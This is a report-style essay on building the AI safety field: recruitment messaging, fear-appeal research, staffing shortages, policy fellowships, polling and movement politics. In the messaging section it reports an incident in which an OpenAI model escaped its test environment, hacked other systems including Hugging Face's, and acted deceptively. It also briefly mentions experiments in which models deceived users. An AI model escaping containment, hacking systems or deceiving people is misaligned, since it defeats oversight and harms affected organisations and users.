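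A few programmes bring research training closer to students. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month fellowship for ten people in Cape Town, run by AI Safety South Africa. The fellows studied how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, under mentors from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and other institutions. The fellowship shows that a local organisation can recruit both fellows and well-known mentors. Ten people are too few for a comparison with MATS, and the harder test is whether the fellows find research jobs afterwards.

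Many of those jobs are far from Cape Town. Kairos hires remotely but describes the San Francisco Bay Area as its centre of gravity. Its standard salary range for senior posts stops at $195,000, but it pays up to $270,000 in the Bay Area and also pays extra in London, Washington, Boston and New York. The extra pay partly reflects higher rents, but also where Kairos most wants its staff to be. A graduate from Accra or Delhi who does well in a remote fellowship may still need a work visa to join most of their colleagues, which gives an employer a reason to choose a similar candidate who doesn't. Starting groups in more countries will produce fewer researchers than it could unless employers also hire people where they live or help them move.

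## Do alarming messages change who joins?

A doom-framed message presents human extinction, or a lasting loss of control over AI, as likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is doom-framed from its title onwards, while a lecture on testing models for deception usually isn't. Whether a doom-framed message is true, whether it persuades people and who responds to it are separate questions. An accurate warning might attract weak researchers, or it might leave most of the public unmoved and still recruit the few people the field most needs.

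No study has compared AI safety recruits by the kind of message that first reached them. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on fear in health campaigns, tests of AI messages on the general public, and surveys of people already in the field.

### Who might respond?

Critics expect doom-framed messages to attract the wrong people. A warning about extinction may appeal to people who are already anxious, because it seems to explain their anxiety. It may also appeal to people who like certainty, since it offers only survival or ruin, and to people who already expect disaster and want to hear others agree. Researchers who work with data, however, may decide that the field isn't serious. A letter in The Batch, a machine learning newsletter, calls warnings of an AI takeover closer to science fiction than to science, and says that some scientists and companies gain from spreading fear.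 Gates and Burns's participants also disliked an emphasis on fear. But someone who doesn't believe the warning might not have joined after a gentler message either.

Defenders of doom-framed messages expect them to attract committed people. Safety research often pays less than other AI work and offers a less certain career, and someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake has a strong reason to accept those drawbacks. A milder message might bring in people who find safety an interesting branch of machine learning but leave when a better offer comes. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious.

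All these effects could occur at once in different people. The table lists data that would support each.

| Proposed effect of doom-framed messages | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| They attract anxious people | People who respond had higher anxiety scores before they saw the message than people who respond to other messages |
| They attract people who are certain or already convinced | People who respond gave high risk estimates beforehand, and change them less after hearing good counterarguments |
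| They repel empirical researchers | Published researchers reply less often to a doom-framed email than to a technical one from the same sender |
| They attract people ready to make sacrifices | Recruits accept larger pay cuts and stay in safety work longer |

The timing of the anxiety test matters because a frightening message can make people anxious as well as attract anxious people.

### Do frightened recruits do worse research?

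One critic of AI safety recruitment imagines a conversation in which a newcomer hears about superintelligence and, after years of effort, becomes an AI researcher. The newcomer then learns that this work is harmful and switches to safety, but hears that others would have tackled the new topic anyway. Each time, the newcomer gives in and starts again. The critic thinks such people override their own interests partly to win the community's approval, which leaves them dependent on others to notice the next mistake.

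The critic would rather encourage curiosity, integrity and emotional health. Ten years ago, an AI researcher who cared more about understanding than about citations might have invented mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, without thinking about safety. Fear, like concern for citations, could suppress curiosity, because someone who expects disaster within three years may feel unable to spend a month on a puzzling result with no obvious use.

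The argument is as much about approval as about fear, so it also counts against personal recruitment. A student whose friends all work on AI safety risks losing more approval than someone who watched a film alone.

Defenders of alarming messages often argue that urgency has motivated excellent work in other fields. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, and the project built a working weapon in about three years. In 2020, several teams developed effective Covid vaccines in less than a year. But these teams knew roughly what they had to make and could test whether it worked. The mRNA vaccines also drew on decades of earlier research that few funders had wanted to support. Urgency may therefore help more with well-defined safety problems, such as testing a model for a known kind of deception, than with working out what would make a far more capable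 system safe.

The Manhattan Project also shows the danger of fear as a motive. Many physicists joined because they feared a German bomb, but Germany was nowhere near building one, and nearly all the physicists on the project kept working after they learned this.

### What do fear experiments show?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that stress the harm people will suffer if they ignore some advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals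 backfired, and no support for the theory that strong fear works less well than moderate fear.

Judging by research on fear appeals, alarming messages are probably better at getting people to sign a petition than at getting them to change profession. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do only once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a repeated behaviour such as exercise, and becoming a safety researcher takes years. They also worked better when they assured people that they could follow the advice or that following it would help. It is hard to assure people that one more researcher will prevent extinction while telling them it is almost certain.

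The analysis provides little evidence about whom alarming messages attract. Fear appeals had more effect on audiences with a higher proportion of women. If that pattern held for AI safety, alarming messages might bring more women into a mostly male field. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested whether fear works better on people who have barely considered changing their behaviour or on those close to doing so, and found support for neither idea. The research therefore gives no reason to reserve alarming messages for either group.

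Even in health research, there is little evidence on whether alarming messages change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear had generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people had the injection.

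### How does the public react to warnings about AI?

Headlines about existential risk from AI can change beliefs slightly, but the changes are too small to be more than weak evidence that such headlines lead people to change career. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for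 the number of tests. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely.

Campaigners have tested which messages might prompt political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each group. Jobs and children scored best overall and existential risk worst. The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the group that student recruiters care most about.

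A message that comes last in such a test could still be the best one for recruitment. If one American in a thousand were suited to safety research, the sample would have contained about one such person, whose choices would barely have affected the averages. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that people in AI safety are unusual. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved "all" of the field's members to act, but they offer no survey to support this.

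Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. Their collection of fear research included 248 studies, 89 of which used such messages. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, which fits later evidence better.

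Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and acted deceptively. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

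The report gives no sample size or scores. The second script also dropped a weak argument that AI makes people stupid and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Still, the result suggests that evidence of real misbehaviour, which many machine-learning researchers had also asked for, can make a frightening claim more believable.

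*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal account from the same year, describes a similar reaction. The writer was "freaked out" in 2022 by Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, but did little about it. Later, while becoming more involved in AI safety, the writer found more moderate arguments more convincing. Extinction began to feel like a real possibility only after the Hugging Face incident.

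Believing that extinction is likely doesn't seem to make people treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and the gap could come from rounding. Still, 2% of American voters is several million people, far more than the field could hire, though recruiters would need to know whether any of them could do the work.

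### What are people in the field like?

The Harvard book talk gives some direct evidence that alarming messages attract people who are already convinced. Kestin and Soares found that 93% of the 89 people they tracked agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, and most of the audience were not students.

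The talk also raised newcomers' confidence in their own risk estimates. Among people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 in the whole audience. That is consistent with the worry about certainty, but people should usually become somewhat more confident after spending an hour learning about an unfamiliar subject.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on the personalities of about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists in 2024. Both groups scored significantly higher than the general population for neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions such as worry. This is limited evidence that the field attracts anxious people, because AE Studio found its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and a 2018 survey with about 1,600 responses found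 lower neuroticism among effective altruists. AE Studio also didn't ask respondents which messages had drawn them in, and people may have become more anxious after joining.

The researchers also did not seem especially fatalistic. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and they generally doubted that existing research was on track to solve alignment. But most did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, within five years. They were also more hopeful about progress on alignment than they thought their colleagues were. Leaders of alignment organisations were especially optimistic by temperament. Even if alarming messages attract pessimists, there is no sign in this survey that pessimists run the field, although leaders probably need some optimism to start an organisation.

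Fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk. This is some evidence against the idea that the field attracts people eager to risk their careers, but caution itself might lead someone to accept lower pay to prevent a disaster.

### Distress, burnout and departures

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay by someone who joined the LessWrong community in 2011, says that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into giving money, frightening others or joining alignment research. It argues that alarm makes sense in a short emergency such as a house fire, but only exhausts people when the danger unfolds over decades, and that people burn out when a problem seems desperate and nothing they do appears to help. The writer also blames fear for dishonesty and contempt for outsiders, and recalls that people were drawn to the community in the early 2010s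 by hope for a better future.

The essay offers no measurements, and its writer admits that the diagnosis may be wrong. The writer had earlier described fear of AI as a kind of addiction. Some readers recognised themselves in that description, while others replied that they had no such feelings and still expected AI to wipe out humanity.

Personal accounts do show that the distress can be severe. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 list spent nearly a year burned out and wept at night. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how the same list frightened its writer into doing very little. Another person had talked with at least a hundred people as they came to take such scenarios seriously, and thought the process was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some of those people agonised over whether they could still justify buying a cup of hot chocolate.

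Distress in AI safety may be no more common than in other demanding work. In one comparison, 45% of people in the field had considered cutting back or leaving, while 51% of people in the other group had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the figures give no reason to think the field is exceptional. People in AI safety also face repeated rejections, short grants and uncertain jobs, any of which could cause distress even in someone who isn't worried about extinction.

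Fear can also lead people to leave AI companies. Booth (2026) reports in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he believed the AI race was putting humanity at risk. His case doesn't show that an alarming message recruited him, but it does show why simply counting departures would be misleading. Someone may leave because of burnout or because they take the danger more seriously than their employer does.

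### How could someone test it?

A recruiter could start with an experiment, emailing 20,000 established researchers one of two accurate messages, chosen at random for each person. One would open with the argument that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the other with experiments in which models deceived their users. Both would end with the same offer of a call. At Arkose's response rate of 2.3%, each message would get about 230 replies.

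That sample would be large enough to detect an increase in the response rate from 2.3% to about 3%. It would also show whether one message attracted people with stronger publication records, if the two groups differed by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. It would be much less useful for comparing the research they went on to do. If a tenth of those who replied moved into safety work, each group would contain only 23 people, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. To detect smaller differences, several organisations would have to run the same test and combine their results.

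An experiment with students could distinguish whom a message attracts from how it changes them. Researchers would first give students at several universities a general careers questionnaire that measured anxiety, openness to counterarguments and research experience. Some weeks later, they would invite all the students to the same introductory course, choosing each student's invitation message at random. Graders who didn't know which message a student had received would mark the final projects. Follow-up surveys over three years would record who was still doing safety work, how their mentors rated that work, and who had burned out.

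## Does broad outreach supply policy staff, operations staff and public support?

Field-builders usually judge outreach by the researchers it produces, which may undercount its benefits. Research organisations also need people to raise money, run programmes, manage staff and explain results, and governments need officials who understand AI. Legislators are unlikely to pass strong laws that voters don't want. A film that recruited no researchers might still be worth its cost if it brought in some of these other people or won public support.

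Suppose a laboratory has money for 12 researchers but only two managers, who can each supervise four. A film that recruits a ninth researcher adds nothing because nobody has time to supervise them, but a film that recruits a third manager lets the laboratory hire four more researchers. Counting only the researchers each film recruited would miss this, scoring the first film at one and the second at zero.

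### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. Its organisers had run training programmes for two years and spoken with about 30 senior leaders in the field over the previous six months. They concluded that generalists had become harder to find than researchers. The table gives their estimates.

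| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | About 20 | About 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | About 300 |
| People already doing the work | A few thousand | A few hundred |
| Qualified applicants for a typical opening | Dozens | None to five |

Relative to their numbers, generalists already get their share of training places. Research fellowships would train seven or eight times as many people as other fellowships, but by the same estimates there are roughly ten times as many researchers as other staff.

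The last row is stronger evidence of a shortage. Openings outside research often drew hundreds of applications, but at most five came from people who were committed to the mission, knew the field well and were generally competent. These numbers come from experience and anecdote, since nobody has compiled hiring records across the field. Kairos and Constellation also had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were launching a programme to address it.

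One likely cause is that generalists have no equivalent of the researcher's route through courses, SPAR and MATS. The usual path is to run a strong student group and hope that a field-building organisation offers a job. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing programmes led to only five to ten such hires a year. Employers are also wary of beginners in operations, because a mistake with payroll or visas can damage a whole organisation, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

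A critic had made a similar argument in 2025, after finishing a selective fellowship for people not yet at university and then failing for six months to get into anything else. The critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. The critic also cited a survey in which 25 leaders in effective altruism named leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit.

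The critic mainly argued that research fellowships filter people for every kind of job. Someone better at research than 94% of applicants would narrowly miss a place, even though they might be in the top 1% at advocacy. The critic added that fellows later fill many of the management and policy posts, where they rely on their second-best skills. Kairos and Constellation said that research fellows rarely move into other work. Both could be right, because if only 5% of 2,000 fellows moved, that would still be 100 people, a large share of a workforce of a few hundred.

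An experienced manager disagreed that employers were making a mistake. The manager would hire a former MATS fellow over an outsider with a business degree, because an employer can teach a researcher to manage people adequately but can't easily teach a manager enough technical judgement to set priorities. But the manager also recalled four good hires with unusual backgrounds, and thought the team might easily have rejected two or three of them if someone else had read their applications. That supports the critic's suspicion that employers overlook good people whose experience they don't recognise.

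### Too few applicants, or too few who qualify?

This evidence suggests that the field needs more people in non-research roles, and broad outreach could reach some of them. But if hundreds of people apply for each job, lack of reach is not the main problem. Employers want applicants who already know AI safety well, and a film for beginners can't produce them quickly.

A separate 2026 study suggests that a large number of applications no longer shows much genuine interest, because language models have made applying so easy. Generalists who were trying to enter the field ran the study, using seven interviews and one written response from staff at AI safety organisations. Some open hiring rounds also drew few applications. Most of the organisations relied on personal connections to fill these jobs, so a capable outsider may never hear of a vacancy or may lose out to someone the staff already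 know.

Whether more publicity would help depends on who responds. Suppose an opening draws 300 applications and three are suitable. If publicity doubled the applications and the new applicants were just as good, the employer would gain three suitable candidates and spend 50 more hours reading, at ten minutes per application. That would be well worth the time for a senior post. If the new applicants had only just heard of AI safety, the employer might spend the same 50 hours and find nobody suitable.

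Of the three things employers want, knowledge of the field is the easiest to supply, because free introductory courses already exist. Management skill takes years to develop, so outreach has to find people who already have it. A film that leads an experienced charity manager to take a course might do more to ease the shortage than one that inspires ten students.

Broad outreach has produced at least one public communicator. According to Transformer, John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI until he came across an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs two organisations that explain the dangers of AI to the public. A recruiter working from a list of machine-learning authors would never have contacted him, and a count of researchers would not include him. This one case doesn't show how often mass media recruits communicators.

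### How much does a newcomer need to know?

Kairos and Constellation's announcement divided operations work into two kinds. Finance, law and human resources need professional expertise, and organisations can usually hire outsiders for these roles. General roles, such as running a fellowship or finding talent, need someone who understands the field well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. If that is right, general roles are the hardest to fill, and broad outreach helps least with them.

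In the interview study, by contrast, several participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most general roles within weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to acquire. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. They learned the background in weeks and made the organisation much more effective. The participant who did the most hiring thought experience at other nonprofits was the best sign of a good operations candidate.

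One reader doubted that anyone could learn so fast without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claim it is possible have low standards. The reader also warned that people can easily reduce the field's competing views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. Even hiring an outsider for a specialist job has a downside, in this reader's view, because another organisation may later hire that person for a role that doesn't suit them.

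The two accounts disagree partly because they describe different jobs. An accountant needs to know little about deceptive AI models, while someone choosing which research programmes to fund needs to know a great deal. Research managers fall in between, and the interviewees disagreed about how much they need to know. The accounts also differ about whether junior or senior people are in short supply. Kairos and Constellation wanted to train ambitious junior people, whereas the interviewees said there were plenty of those and too few senior ones.

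There is little data to support either account. The interviews covered mostly field-building and governance organisations, and staff at one small research organisation said they had no serious shortage because a referral had filled their last vacancy. The Generator Residency will provide a partial test. It aimed to place most of its job-seeking residents within a year of finishing in August 2026, so its results won't be complete until late summer 2027.

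If experienced outsiders can learn quickly, the best remedy for the shortage may be to introduce them to employers. Someone who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to read of a shortage, because the bootcamp attracted many accomplished professionals who wanted to work in AI safety, often as generalists. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports interviews with thirteen experienced career changers who found the field hard to enter, which also suggests that outreach has already reached some of the people employers need.

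Some outsiders have been hired and then felt unwelcome. A reader of Transformer wrote that outsiders take the courses, volunteer and finally get a job, only to find the culture hostile. Another said that colleagues make anyone who doesn't expect doom feel crazy. These complaints are anonymous, but publicity won't solve a staff shortage at an organisation that drives experienced people away.

### How do policy staff reach government?

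The best-documented route into American AI policy is a selective fellowship. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find full-time posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and 2025, mainly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training 35 more in 2026. TechCongress runs a similar programme for Congress alone. Its *Where They're Serving* reports that it placed 15 technologists there in 2026. They advise on AI and other subjects, such as cybersecurity and energy.

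Fifty Horizon fellows a year is far fewer people than a film can reach, but each can advise lawmakers directly. Earlier fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handle much of the legislation on technology.

Horizon says that every fellow has found a placement. In its call for the 2026 fellowship, it added that more than 90% of its alumni had moved into full-time policy or government roles afterwards, including at the State Department and the Department of Defense. As with research fellowships, some of these people would have entered these roles without help. The figures also don't measure whether the fellows improved any law or decision.

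Horizon is selective, but it advertises widely. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) invited students and recent graduates at a public university in New York State to apply for posts lasting up to two years. The University of Wisconsin's public policy school, the La Follette School, advertised a second Horizon programme, aimed partly at mid-career professionals. According to its *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the programme offers money and contacts to professionals who need three to twelve months to move into AI policy. Horizon prefers applicants who have already worked on AI or public policy.

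Horizon also thinks it could use more good applicants, and early in 2026 it was looking for a director of talent or outreach to increase the number and quality of people it supports. Broad outreach could help by interesting lawyers, officials and economists in AI before they see advertisements like these. Nobody has published figures on how many Horizon fellows first heard of AI risk through a film, book or podcast.

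### The politics of donor-funded experts

Donor-funded policy work is politically vulnerable because critics can say rich people are buying influence. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the commentator Anton Leicht warned in 2025 that senior Trump administration officials were watching who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice they could trace to the main donors.

By September 2026, the Trump administration was publicly hostile to effective altruism. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused organisations linked to effective altruism of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Two days later, in the conservative *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are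 behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI.

Critics on the left, like those on the right, suspect the donors' motives. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

Congress could instead employ its own experts. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995. Public salaries would remove the suspicion that staff serve a donor. A new office would still have to recruit people who understand AI, and former fellows would be strong candidates.

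Switching from fellowships to films wouldn't avoid the criticism, because the same foundation funds both. Films might be less open to it in one way, since viewers can judge a film's arguments for themselves, while voters rarely see the advice that committee staff give.

### Is explaining AI worth more than research?

Some people in the field think that producing researchers was never the main benefit of recruitment. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader argued that very little of the field's effect comes from its research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, how much is at stake and what might reduce the danger. The reader also valued tools that could help countries or companies coordinate, and thought one more technical project was unlikely to make a big difference.

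Another reader suggested that half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year may never catch up with AI systems' research ability. The reader added that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, but conceded that the problem is much smaller in policy and communications.

Nobody in the exchange measured the effect of research or of explanation, and the two are hard to separate. Campaigners who warn voters about models that deceive their users rely on experiments that researchers ran, and without new findings they would eventually run out of convincing things to explain. Focus groups responded better to a real incident than to famous people's warnings, which suggests that such evidence matters to the public too.

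The grantmaker who wrote the original post makes a related argument for field-building, which is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. The grantmaker therefore thinks that many recent recruits to research and policy organisations would do more good by founding or joining organisations that recruit others. This is true only if the friend wouldn't have joined anyway and finds useful work, which is harder to guarantee when employers reject most applicants. Still, the argument is another reason to value the communicators and organisers whom outreach might recruit.

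### What do voters think, and did outreach persuade them?

Most Americans already favour much of what AI safety campaigners want. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. About three-quarters wanted companies to slow down or to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

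Other polls that autumn had similar results. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

Given these majorities, a campaign for safety standards has few opponents left to convert. It could do much more to make the subject a priority for voters, few of whom put AI among their top issues in the poll Jain reported. People's main worry also differs from the field's. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves.

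There is little evidence that films, books or campaigns produced these opinions. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. The documentary *The AI Doc* opened three days before Quinnipiac published the March results, so almost its whole release fell between the two polls. Opinions about extinction, which the question didn't cover, may have changed more. Kestin and Soares note that few researchers have studied how people's views of AI risk change after they hear arguments about it.

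Attacks on the movement don't seem to have reduced concern either. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the administration began its campaign, and cites a *Politico* poll where 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll can't show growth, but it suggests that most Americans didn't agree with the president that the danger was a hoax.

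Public opinion has affected at least one important vote. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht credits popular opposition, which the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped turn into pressure on Republicans. According to Leicht, the campaign group PauseAI contributed far less. The vote is therefore good evidence that public support matters, but it gives little reason to think that AI safety outreach created that support.

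The November 2026 midterm elections are harder to interpret. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $250 million through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The day after the vote, White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side the super PACs backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their candidates won in safe seats, but White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that those candidates were always going to win.

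Campaigners for regulation saw this as a victory. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quotes the group Public First calling it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats won control of Congress, so many of the Republicans the AI super PACs supported would have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. Someone who votes against a data centre near their home may never have heard of AI alignment. The results show that industry money can't easily overcome public hostility, but not that any film or book caused it.

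### Should AI safety become a mass movement?

Supporters of a mass movement argue that experts can't defeat the industry by themselves. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the laws will reflect whichever organised groups take part. He wants AI safety advocates to ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance and children. He thinks those worries all stem from a few executives and investors holding too much unaccountable power.

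The movement is far from representative. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A 2025 survey by the group Seismic found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, especially in technical roles. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an eight-week fellowship for people who make videos about AI safety, thinks ordinary people can easily understand the danger if someone explains it clearly. Sherman wants local people to spread the message in their own communities because audiences distrust "strangers from a foreign land".

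In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a PauseAI US organiser who used to work on environmental policy says climate campaigning taught him not to trust industry or let it control the story. That advice is harder to follow in AI safety, where people often work at AI companies or hope to. A public movement would depend less on those companies.

Leicht gives the most detailed case against building a public movement, arguing that a movement needs simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A demand to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits and still judge their progress by the number of deaths. An AI safety movement would have no such measure to guide it, because a fall in the risk of extinction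 is invisible.

Leicht therefore expects other causes to take over. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and leaders who want a large following will take up those concerns. Politicians could then satisfy that following with laws that do little about catastrophic risk. Supporters reply that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every group Seismic surveyed, so the issue may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

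A second danger is that organising public concern could make it look fake. Senators took the opposition to the 2025 ban seriously because it seemed spontaneous. If a few wealthy donors had paid for the calling campaign, supporters of the ban could have dismissed every call, including the sincere ones. The administration's later attacks on donor-funded groups make this danger more plausible, although they don't show that lawmakers now ignore ordinary voters.

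Leicht also fears that experts will get the blame for a movement's worst members. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with Sherman two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. *Transformer* argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and that decades of climate campaigning led to few attacks on oil executives.

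Such incidents could also affect recruitment. One commenter in an earlier discussion cited environmentalism as a comparison, saying that it reaches many people but alienates many of the most competent people in the relevant fields. Machine-learning researchers who dislike speculation and fear may be just as reluctant to join a cause they associate with protests.

A reply to Leicht, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, objects that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide which people hear about the greatest danger to their families. Leicht answered that anyone who wants to take part should, and that the essay was aimed at movements that donors deliberately build. That position allows for books and films that explain the issue honestly, and for Leicht's own alternative of supporting separate groups with narrow concerns, such as groups of young people,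 artists or workers. Such groups can speak for real members, and a mistake by one does less damage to the rest.

### The risk of partisan division

Public support would be much less useful if it came from only one party. So far, concern about AI spans both. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bipartisan backlash that forced the industry's super PACs to change tactics. But the parties already differ in how concerned they are. In the poll that Fortune reported, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The public did not clearly trust either party more on the issue.

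Several things could widen the gap. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, which makes the movement an easy target for a Republican administration. Democrats who won in November by attacking data centres have a reason to claim the issue. A reader of Transformer worried that an alliance with left-wing causes would widen the gap faster, and argued that the populist right can be just as hostile to mass unemployment and human extinction if campaigners describe them in its terms.

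The AI watchdog Public First Action has launched a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That sum would pay for more than 90 films like the one about *AI 2027*, so the organisers evidently think a general message won't reach conservatives on its own. Nobody has yet published evidence that the project changed conservatives' views.

A partisan split would also make it harder to recruit policy staff. Horizon depends on congressional offices and federal agencies to accept its fellows, and control of both shifts between the parties. If Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, their offices might turn away even well-qualified fellows, and conservatives interested in AI might not apply.

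## Does wider recruitment protect against uniform thinking?

Some critics think AI safety risks becoming an intellectual monoculture, in which most members of the field share the same assumptions, sources and methods. Recruiting more widely will protect against this only if people who arrive by new routes still think differently after the field has selected and trained them.

### How narrow is the field?

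Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who work, live and socialise together in a handful of buildings, mainly in London, Berkeley and San Francisco. Many also depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, is one example of these ties. It began as a project of another AI safety nonprofit, its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

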